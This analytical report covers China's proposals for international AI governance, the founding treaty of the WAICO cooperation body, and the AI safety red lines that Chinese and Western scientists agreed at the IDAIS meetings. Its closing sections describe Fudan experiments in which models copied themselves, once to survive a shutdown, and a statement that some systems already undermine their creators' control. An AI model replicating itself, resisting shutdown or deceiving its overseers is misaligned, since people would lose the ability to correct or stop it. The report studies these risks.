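# China's government and scientists on AI racing, cooperation and international governance

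## What does China's government propose for governing AI between countries?

Since 2023 China's government has published a series of proposals on how states should govern artificial intelligence (AI) together. The two most important are the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced on 18 October 2023 (the 2023 Initiative), and the Global AI Governance Action Plan, a 13-point document released in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (the 2025 Action Plan). China also sponsored a United Nations resolution on AI in 2024. In July 2026 it and other states founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Leading Chinese scientists have separately signed statements with Western colleagues on dangers that advanced AI must never pose. The background to all of this is China's competition with the United States,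 whose companies build the strongest models and whose government restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

China's core official position, which has changed little, is that every country has an equal right to develop AI, richer countries should help poorer ones do so, the UN should be the main forum, and people should keep the technology under control. This position doesn't create legal obligations for anyone, including China.

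### Who speaks for China, and with what weight

Xi and Premier Li Qiang make the major announcements. Xi presented the 2023 Initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. Li proposed WAICO at the 2025 World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai where China makes many of its announcements on AI governance. A year later, Xi gave the conference's keynote, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026).

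The foreign ministry presents these proposals abroad. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese bureaucracy written after the May 2026 summit between Xi and President Trump, Matt Sheehan says this work is done by the ministry's Department of Arms Control, whose head is also coordinator for AI affairs. Chinese AI companies are regulated by a different body, the Cyberspace Administration of China. This internet regulator has written most of the country's binding rules on AI but has little experience of discussing them with foreign officials. A third body, the National Development and Reform Commission, plans the economy and coordinates AI policy between ministries, a role that Beijing has never made public. Sheehan says the real power lies with the Communist Party commissions above all three. The think tank Asia Society, in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic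 Complexities*, adds that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. China's diplomats therefore cannot themselves enforce the promises they make to foreign governments.

The texts also differ in authority. An initiative in Xi's name sets a policy that officials repeat for years. In July 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the coordinator for AI affairs, was still describing China's work as carrying out the 2023 Initiative, according to the foreign ministry's notice *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026). An action plan turns such a policy into a list of tasks, and a white paper explains policy to outsiders. A General Assembly resolution doesn't bind states either, but it is harder to dismiss as one country's view because other governments have accepted its wording. Only domestic regulations and mandatory standards bind Chinese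 companies.

### The two meanings of anquan

The Chinese word *anquan*, which appears in all these documents, is hard to translate because it means both "safety" (freedom from accident) and "security" (protection from attack). Official translators choose between them case by case. The English version of the 2023 Initiative says AI should become "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", but two years later the official English uses "safety" in what is plainly the same formula. Outside translators face the same choice. *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019), a translation by Stanford University's DigiChina project, uses "security" for a discussion that ranges from Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Stephen Hawking's warnings, which most English speakers would call safety.

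The word *anquan* also covers the security of the regime. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) examines standards that the Cyberspace Administration issued in March 2025 in the name of AI safety. The standards require developers to guard against 31 risks and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity, top the list of risks. The China Media Project concludes that Western researchers who see China converging on their own idea of safety are partly misreading the word. This warning is fair when a sentence uses *anquan* without saying what the danger is, but it applies less to texts that describe the danger, as some Chinese texts now do.

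### The 2023 Initiative

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the full text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) two days after Xi's speech. It has a preamble and eleven paragraphs of proposals. China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, sent it to the Secretary-General for circulation to all member states, in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*.

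Equality between states is the most distinctive part of China's proposal. China wants every state to have the same right to build and use AI, whatever its size, strength or "social system", so a one-party state would have the same claim to the technology as a democracy. China calls for sharing AI knowledge and for making the technology public under open-source terms. It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

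China is answering American export controls with these last two clauses, though it names no country. Washington had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules on 17 October 2023, the day before Xi spoke. The supply-chain clause fits the chip rules themselves, and the clause on exclusive groups fits the American effort to bring allies into them. Xi repeated the complaint in Shanghai in July 2026, when he objected to the "overstretching" of national security, as Ng and Chan (2026) reported in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*.

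China's government proposes a system of safety testing and assessment "based on AI risk levels", with different tiers and categories of AI handled differently. It also wants developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The proposal does not specify who would set the risk levels, who would do the testing or what would happen to a system that failed.

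Other paragraphs deal with misuse by terrorists and criminals, privacy, discrimination and ethics, and call on countries, especially major ones, to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI. Another, on sovereignty, says that suppliers of AI should obey the laws of the countries they sell to, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". The political sense of *anquan* is visible here in the English text.

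China supports discussions within the UN on setting up an international body to govern AI. It says decisions should be made by consensus, with full respect for differences in national policy. Consensus would give every government something close to a veto, so such a body could hardly impose a limit that China or the United States opposed.

*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), the ministry's summary from the day of the speech, lists equality, risk-based testing, the UN and help for developing countries among the initiative's core components. It keeps the word "controllable" but leaves out the sentence on human control.

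### The 2025 Action Plan

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) came out three days after the White House published its own AI Action Plan. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs names the World AI Conference as the publisher, and the text has no signatures. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs* (2025), Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu thanked "all countries" for contributing to the plan's adoption and said the plan would turn agreed principles into concrete actions.

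Eight of the 13 points (1 to 7 and 9) are about development and use. They cover digital infrastructure, joint research, AI in industry and farming, computing power and clean electricity, open-source communities, data, energy efficiency, and adoption by public services. Their tone is eager, and point 2, for example, encourages "bold experimentation and exploration" and the removal of technology barriers.

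Four points deal with rules and institutions. In point 8, China backs technical standards set through established bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. In point 11, it describes the UN as the "main channel" and supports two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Point 12 is about capacity building, which means helping poorer countries develop and use AI through training, computing power, data and models. In point 13, China encourages exchanges between companies, researchers and think tanks.

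Point 10 is the main point on safety. It calls for "timely risk assessment of AI" and "targeted prevention and response measures", leading to "a widely recognized safety governance framework". It also proposes tiered management, a "risk testing and evaluation system", shared information about threats, and the development of emergency response. It further calls for better data security, more research on making AI interpretable, ways to trace AI services to prevent misuse, and open platforms for sharing good practice. Smaller safety clauses appear in point 5 (guidelines for open-source communities), point 9 (regular safety checks on public-sector systems) and point 12 (mutual recognition of safety assessments).

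Emergency response and the sharing of threat information are substantive additions, since both address the possibility that something could go wrong quickly and across borders. The preamble also uses graver language, describing the risks as "unprecedented" in 2025 rather than "unpredictable", as in 2023. *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, traced the first official use of "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI to an earlier leadership document.

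| | 2023 Initiative | 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main additions | (first text) | Computing power, energy, data supply, standards bodies, emergency response, sharing of threat information |
| Dropped from the 2023 text | (first text) | Opposition to exclusive groups and coercive measures; military AI; terrorist misuse; the sentence on human control; the call for a new UN institution |
| Legally binding content | None | None |
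| Loss of control (people can no longer correct or stop a system) | Not named; AI should "always" stay under human control | Not named; only "controllability" |
| Limits on developing the most advanced systems | None | None |
| Verification that states keep their promises | None | None; states could recognise each other's safety assessments |

China still treats the 2023 Initiative as policy, so the points dropped from the conference document have not necessarily been abandoned. An attack on American sanctions would have been out of place in a document that thanks all countries for their help. It is harder to explain in this way why the sentence on human control was dropped, because hardly any government would have objected to it.

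The 2025 Action Plan's silence on loss of control is even odder given what Chinese regulators were preparing for use at home. In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a non-binding catalogue of risks and remedies. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it explicitly discusses loss of human control and includes circuit breakers and "one-click control" among its remedies for extreme situations. They judge the Framework to be mainly a domestic guide for the technical standards that Chinese developers will have to meet. The Action Plan's silence is therefore weak evidence about what Chinese experts fear, and better evidence of what Beijing wanted to negotiate about with other states in 2025.

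Officials have since become more direct. In September 2026, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun was asked about calls from American technology leaders to slow AI development. He spoke of safeguards to prevent AI "from getting out of control" and pointed to version 3.0 of the Framework, released the day before. The state news agency Xinhua's report, *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), contains no endorsement of a slowdown. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors that China and the United States should ensure AI "remains under human control" and discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). These spoken remarks have less standing than either text.

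### The UN resolution and the white paper

China won its broadest formal support in the period between the two texts, when the UN General Assembly adopted *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) without a vote on 1 July 2024. The non-binding resolution had over 140 sponsors and the support of the United States, as Lederer (2024) reported in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*. An American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI had passed that March with 123 co-sponsors, including China. Bloomberg (2024) saw the two resolutions as part of a competition between rivals to write the rules.

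The Assembly resolves to narrow the AI divide between and within countries. It encourages richer states to offer training, joint laboratories and technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves owners of technology free to refuse. The resolution covers only civilian AI. It refers repeatedly to human rights, a term that appears in neither the 2023 Initiative nor the 2025 Action Plan.

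The Assembly's call for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" serves the same purpose as the 2023 clauses on coercive measures. On the day of the vote, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked a proposed US Treasury rule restricting American investment in Chinese AI and chips, and told reporters that such actions did not foster an inclusive business environment. The US government evidently interpreted the line differently or thought it harmless.

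On 17 June 2026 the State Council Information Office, which publishes the Chinese cabinet's white papers, released *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a long document about reforming the international order with a few passages on AI. The government lists its own proposals, including WAICO, and names AI among the fields that most urgently need better governance. It says AI governance should "guard the red line of security and ethics" but doesn't define that line. It repeats in full its complaint about export controls and mocks "small yards with high walls", a play on Washington's own description of its technology restrictions. It also repeats that it wants weapon systems to stay under human control "at all times" and wants to prevent an AI arms race. The white paper makes no such demand about civilian systems.

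### Diplomacy or safety?

Critics see these texts more as a bid for support from the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) than as a safety programme. Sheehan and Singer, writing in October 2025, judged that Beijing gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They noted that regulators released Framework 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, while at the UN the following week China's diplomats presented a "relatively vague" plan for spreading AI through other countries' economies. In DigiChina's forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, specialists discussed a conference that the organisers described as a crucial venue for pitching an alternative model of AI development.

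Chinese officials and researchers reply that unequal access is itself a failure of governance. Fu said that most people, especially in developing countries, have had no real access to AI or benefit from it, according to China Daily's *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed* (2024). Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai call the "intelligence divide" a new structural inequality, in which poorer countries depend on foreign technology and follow rules made by others. Their colleague Liu Dian praises the 2025 Action Plan in *A new paradigm* (2025) for moving governance from a "technology-centric" to a "development-centric" approach. In October 2026, Guo said that global governance could not become more just without greater capacity in the Global South, and that every country has a right to the foundations of "independent AI development", according to People's Daily's *China welcomes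 more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026).

The critics are right that safety gets little space in the 2025 Action Plan. Only one of the 13 points is devoted to it, and the verbs in that point are mostly "explore", "promote" and "advocate". But the points on development are just as vague, so if China's texts are an offer to the Global South, no recipient could hold China to it. The Action Plan contains no sum of money, amount of computing power or deadline. In the white paper, China reports having provided and mobilised over 177 billion yuan for climate cooperation with developing countries, but the passage on AI capacity building mentions workshops and dialogues and gives no figure.

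The reply is strongest on governance capacity. A state without engineers or computing power cannot test a foreign model and has to rely on the developer's claims. Some of the wording supports this reading. In 2023 China spoke of a gap in "AI and its governance capacity", and point 12 covers safety assessments as well as infrastructure. But better access does not reduce the risk of an accident with a system that only a few American and Chinese laboratories can build. That risk depends on what those laboratories are allowed to do and who can check, and the texts cover neither. The clauses against coercive measures mainly protect China, because it is the main target of the American controls.

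The two aims conflict directly over open-source AI. China promotes it abroad as the cheapest way for poorer countries to catch up. But in Framework 2.0, Chinese experts warn that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that flaws in a base model spread to everything built on it. The 2025 Action Plan addresses the problem in half a sentence, with a call to "clarify and implement the technical safety guidelines for open-source communities".

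## What is the World AI Cooperation Organization, and what can it do?

Unlike China's earlier initiatives and plans, WAICO is based on a treaty, so it has members, dues and voting rules. Its job is to help member states develop and use AI and to coordinate their policies. It has no power to inspect AI companies or punish anyone. In mid-November 2026 China was still setting it up. The treaty takes effect only after three states ratify it, and China had become the first to do so that month.

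### From proposal to treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025, at the opening of the World AI Conference, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). President Xi Jinping promoted the idea on 1 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Gyeongju, South Korea. By June 2026, when the government presented its white paper on global governance, it was stepping up preparations and inviting all countries to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

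Twenty-nine states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan sent deputy prime ministers, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended.

Xi announced the new body the next day in his keynote at the 2026 World AI Conference. The four-day event drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations and 1,568 experts, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Xi presented WAICO as China's response to the Global South. He called AI development "a symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo by one country, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.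 He was presumably referring to the United States.

### The founding agreement

Russia has published the text of the agreement, as Sytnik (2026) notes in *The Intellectual Majority*, a column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through it article by article.

Article 2 lists four purposes:

- to develop and apply AI in a "human-centric" way that makes it available to all
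- to expand cooperation and create a fair, non-discriminatory environment for AI development
- to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI
- to address the risks of AI together and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy systems

Article 3 lists WAICO's functions for pursuing these purposes and limits them to civilian AI. WAICO is to run a platform that matches members' needs with suppliers, help members build capacity, and encourage joint research and open-source development. It is also to align members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to work with the UN and other organisations. Three of the four purposes have clearly matching functions, while the purpose on risk is covered only by the general work on rules, standards and "best practices".

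A Council of all members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. Each member has one vote. The Council must first seek consensus, but if that fails it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all of them voted, 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision. China therefore has no veto and could in principle be outvoted. Allowing decisions without consensus departs from the rule China sought for a UN body in 2023.

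It is less clear how far the Council's decisions could bind members. Magliveras thinks WAICO could produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. In Article 3, however, the members agreed to coordinate, share and build consensus, which suggests softer commitments. None of the functions listed there involves inspecting laboratories, licensing models or imposing penalties.

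Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which sorts countries into ten classes, with an extra class for the least developed. WAICO's Council may also consider each member's ability to pay. WAICO can earn money from cooperative projects, and accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. These rules would allow China, or a Chinese AI company, to pay for much of the work.

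Any state can apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026 (Beijing Daily, *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress*, 2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was the first to ratify and would push to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South (Cao and Sun, *Foreign Ministry Welcomes More Countries to Join*, 2026).

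The low threshold of three ratifications allows an early start, but Magliveras points out that if only three states ratified, two would make a quorum, and WAICO would be little more than a bilateral arrangement. The Council elects its own chairperson, so WAICO cannot have one until the agreement takes effect and the Council exists.

### Who has joined

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table follows the regional grouping in SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which counts Russia as part of Asia. SESEC is a European project that monitors technical standards in China.

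| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |
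| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

That made 37 signatories, and Stanciuc reported 38 on 19 August. Guo gave the same figure in November, so the early rush to sign seems to have ended. Chinese officials call all 38 "founding members", although only 29 signed at the ceremony.

No G7 or EU country has joined. India has not joined either, although the other four original BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa) signed at the ceremony. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference, but Thailand is not on SESEC's list.

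A Chinese government-linked centre estimates that the 37 states account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of advanced AI is much smaller. SESEC notes that most members have limited technological capabilities, and China is the only one whose companies come close to the leading American ones.

### What China offered with it

In his keynote, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. According to Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, he also promised an AI system for early weather warnings in 30 countries, and centres for applying AI that would be set up with regional groups such as the African Union, the Arab League and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN.

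On the same day, the National Development and Reform Commission and other Chinese government departments issued a plan for international cooperation in eight areas. These include data, computing power, open-source development, applications and training, as China Daily reported in *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The plan also calls for cooperation under "AI Plus", China's policy of spreading AI through the whole economy. Along with the plan, the commission published ten case studies of existing projects abroad.

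China's government, not WAICO, made these offers. Xi offered the training places to developing countries in general, so a country may be able to get them without joining WAICO. The numbers are also modest. A thousand places a year, divided equally among the 37 members other than China, would come to about 27 each, and fewer if other developing countries took part.

Some of China's partners want more than training. Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked at the conference for broader access to advanced models and computing power. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, offered to host a WAICO office for Central Asia. The eight-area plan covers computing power, but China Daily reported no amounts or deadlines.

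### WAICO and the United Nations

The UN has its own new AI bodies, a scientific panel and a forum for governments. The General Assembly set their terms in August 2025 in the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence. It published a *Preliminary report* (2026) in July, with the stated aim of weighing risks and opportunities without undue optimism or pessimism. The forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held its first session the same month. Magliveras observes that neither body can lead to binding rules and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

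China backed both bodies in the 2025 Action Plan, but WAICO is outside the UN system. The agreement links WAICO to the UN through a promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and the function of promoting "convergence" with the UN's work on AI.

Guterres treated the two as compatible. He called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". But he also used the occasion to promote the UN's own projects, including a training network that more than 20 countries have joined and a planned fund for AI development. He asked for mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability, which goes well beyond WAICO's listed functions. His presence gave the new body respectability, but it did not make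 WAICO a UN agency or commit the UN to its decisions.

WAICO could still influence the UN's work on AI. Its 38 members make up about a fifth of the General Assembly, and they could agree on positions in Shanghai before a UN debate. Magliveras expects that the UN could invite WAICO as an organisation to take part in the Global Dialogue. He argues that if the UN ever drafted rules, any that WAICO had already written would be an obvious starting point.

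### Is it a Chinese-led bloc?

The main worry about WAICO is that it will spread Chinese technology and standards under an international name. Sytnik, who sits on a Russian expert council on the BRICS group, asks whether it will turn the Global South's numerical majority into technological strength or only widen China's influence. SESEC compares it to the Belt and Road and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the RCC, a body for communications agencies in post-Soviet countries, put "harmonizing technical standards" first among WAICO's main functions.

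This could happen without any pressure from Beijing. If Chinese instructors train a country's engineers, and its regulators copy standards written around Chinese products, Chinese systems become the easiest to buy. Equal votes in the Council would do little to prevent that.

The US government already treats joining WAICO as choosing a side. Stanciuc reported that in August it was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both sides. In *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, Shkurti Özdemir (2026) doubts that states will choose between WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains. The paper argues that governments are trying to manage their dependence on several suppliers at once, for everything from minerals to legal rules.

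Defenders of WAICO reply that existing arrangements leave out most of the world. *Global AI Governance Depends on Action* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, argues that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance. This is a fair criticism of the G7 and the Global Partnership on AI, which is tied to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It is a weaker criticism of the UN, where every member state can take part in the Global Dialogue. The commentary also complains that governance is fragmented, but adding another organisation is unlikely to fix that.

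Neither side has much evidence yet, because WAICO has not adopted any standards or run any programmes. The voting rules are evidence against its being a bloc under Chinese command, although the distribution of money and technology among the members supports that view. A clearer test will come if the Council adopts technical standards that differ from those of the International Telecommunication Union and members write the Council's standards into law.

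### What membership would mean for Lesotho

Lesotho, a founding signatory with just over two million people, is an example of what membership would require of a small state. Once it ratifies the agreement, it will owe an annual contribution. The Council has not yet set the amounts, but Lesotho would probably pay the lowest rate because it is one of the world's least developed countries. To leave, it would have to give a year's notice and pay any dues it owed.

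In return, Lesotho would get the same vote as China and a say in any common standards. It could seek training and joint research, and use the matching platform to look for a supplier of, for example, a crop-disease model in Sesotho. The agreement doesn't guarantee Lesotho any particular amount of computing power, money or training.

Suppose a company in a member state, most likely China, then trained a model that its own engineers could not reliably shut down. Lesotho could raise the matter in the Council. The Council could ask China for information, set up a working group or try to agree on guidelines, and with enough votes it could do this over China's objection. But WAICO has no inspectors and no stated right to see the company's test results. Only the Chinese authorities, acting under Chinese law, could fine the company or order it to stop.

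If the model were military, it would fall outside WAICO's remit. If the company were American, the Council would have no responsible government among its members to question.

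## What have Chinese scientists said about dangerous AI?

Since 2023 several of China's best-known computer scientists have warned that advanced AI could escape human control or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Their warnings have come mainly in joint statements with Western colleagues, which are far more specific than the 2023 Initiative or WAICO's founding agreement. In Beijing in March 2024 they named five red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should have. Chinese laboratories have since tested models against similar red lines. It is less clear whether the scientists have changed what the government does.

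### The dialogues and their Chinese signatories

The statements come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of private meetings. Four computer scientists convened the first near Oxford in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum runs the series with local partners and takes no money from AI companies, according to IDAIS.

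The table combines the signature lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* with profiles from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

| Signatory | Post | Connection to the state | Statements signed, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's College of AI; China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize | Member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; Xi praised his work in a public letter in 2024 | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
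| Ya-Qin Zhang | Founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research; former president of the internet company Baidu | Foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering | Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Xue Lan | Dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College | Outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet; chaired an advisory body on AI for the science ministry | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
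| Fu Ying | Head of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy | Former vice foreign minister | Beijing, Venice, Shanghai |
| Zeng Yi | Director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Member of a national committee on AI governance | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |

The signatories in Beijing included Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner ByteDance. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-backed think tank, signed in Shanghai.

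The signatories of the first statement, which was short and general, called for coordinated global action to stop uncontrolled AI development from "posing unacceptable risks to humanity", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Yao has since been much blunter, including in China. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

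### The five red lines

The state-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence co-hosted the second IDAIS meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The meeting produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The signatories wrote that unsafe AI might threaten humanity's existence "within our lifetimes" and presented their five red lines as the start of a longer list.

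| Red line | Exact condition | Where the wording leaves room for dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | No system may have the ability to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Creating new systems of similar or greater ability counts too | Whether an order counts as approval, and how much help counts as assistance |
| Power-seeking | No system should "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | How much is "unduly" |
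| Weapons | No system may "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons | What to compare the system with: a search engine, a textbook or an expert |
| Cyberattacks | No system may have the ability to "autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | How large a loss is serious, and whether an attack is autonomous if a person picks the target |
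| Deception | No system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines | How often is "consistently", and how anyone would notice |

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid having an ability, so a system can cross them without doing harm. The power-seeking line forbids only conduct, so a regulator might not see a breach until it had happened. The deception line protects all the others, because a test is unreliable if the system can mislead the tester.

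To enforce the lines, the signatories wanted governments to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Officials would then know about the most advanced systems in their country and could stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would adopt matching requirements, and an international audit would check them. Countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to use tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs to show that their systems would not cross a line. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

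Restricting market access is the strongest of these measures, since it would penalise a country without needing a world police force. It is also the hardest to reconcile with Chinese diplomacy, because Beijing objects to coercive trade measures and wants governance to respect differences in national policy. The Chinese scientists nonetheless endorsed foreign audits backed by trade penalties.

### Testing the self-replication line

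Nine months later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai announced in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two models had already crossed the replication line. They tested systems built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, both of which anyone could download. A trial succeeded if the system, without human help, made a separate copy of itself that kept running. The Qwen system succeeded in nine trials out of ten and the Llama system in five, and neither ever refused. OpenAI and Google had rated the replication risk of their own, more capable models as low.

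In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the Fudan researchers reported that 11 of 32 systems replicated themselves and that more capable models tended to do better. All these models are now well behind the frontier.

The systems crossed the line that the scientists drew in Beijing, on the reading that fits its text better. On that reading, which a regulator could defend, the line forbids being *able* to copy without approval and assistance, and a system that needs no help when a researcher gives the order would need none when a criminal gave it. The researchers had told each system to replicate itself, so a developer could argue that this order was "explicit human approval" and that the equipment the team supplied was assistance.

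Even on that reading, the result is weak evidence of how close a real escape is. The systems ran on the researchers' own machines with their files at hand, whereas a model escaping from a company would have to get past the company's security and find computers to run on. The study also did not show that a system would copy itself unprompted. When one copied itself to survive a shutdown, a person had set this up beforehand. In one failed trial, the system accidentally shut down the model it was running on. Pan and colleagues' warning that AI systems could form a species and collude against people goes well beyond these results.

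### What the later meetings added

According to the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, its head, Brian Tse, cited the red lines to ministers at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 and called for continuous testing and for agreed responses when a model came too close to crossing them.

The scientists worked out a similar scheme in Venice that September. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from their competition over AI. They made three proposals:

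- **Emergency preparedness.** National safety authorities would meet in an international body and agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", or warning signs that trigger a response.
- **Safety assurance.** Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that the system is safe, for independent audit. States could require experts to approve the case before any further training or release.
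- **Verification.** Researchers would develop ways for states to check the claims of developers and of each other, using audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips.

Verification was the most important addition, because a government has little reason to restrain its own companies if it cannot tell whether a rival is doing the same. The scientists seem to have been less settled on how much funding safety should get. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Gardels, includes a version in which safety funds would grow to a third of AI research and development, but the archived text says only "a significant fraction".

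The July 2025 meeting in Shanghai focused on deception. The signatories said that some existing systems had already shown the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", a danger they had treated as a future one in Beijing. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations, systems that are safe by design, and red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate standards. The meeting ended on 25 July, and the participants presented the statement to senior Chinese officials. The 2025 Action Plan, which does not mention loss of control, came out the next day, but its text was presumably finished by then.

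The fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, turned to the misuse of AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Wide-Scale Harm to Society* (2026) includes the meeting's full statement in Chinese and English. The signatories, including Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, predicted that within a year groups or individuals with very limited means would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly. The statement mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of several future dangers.

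They asked governments and developers to set thresholds of hacking ability that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and said that the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They argued that delay matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and nobody can recall them. Such delays would heavily affect Chinese developers, many of whom release open-weight models.

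### From red lines to yellow lines

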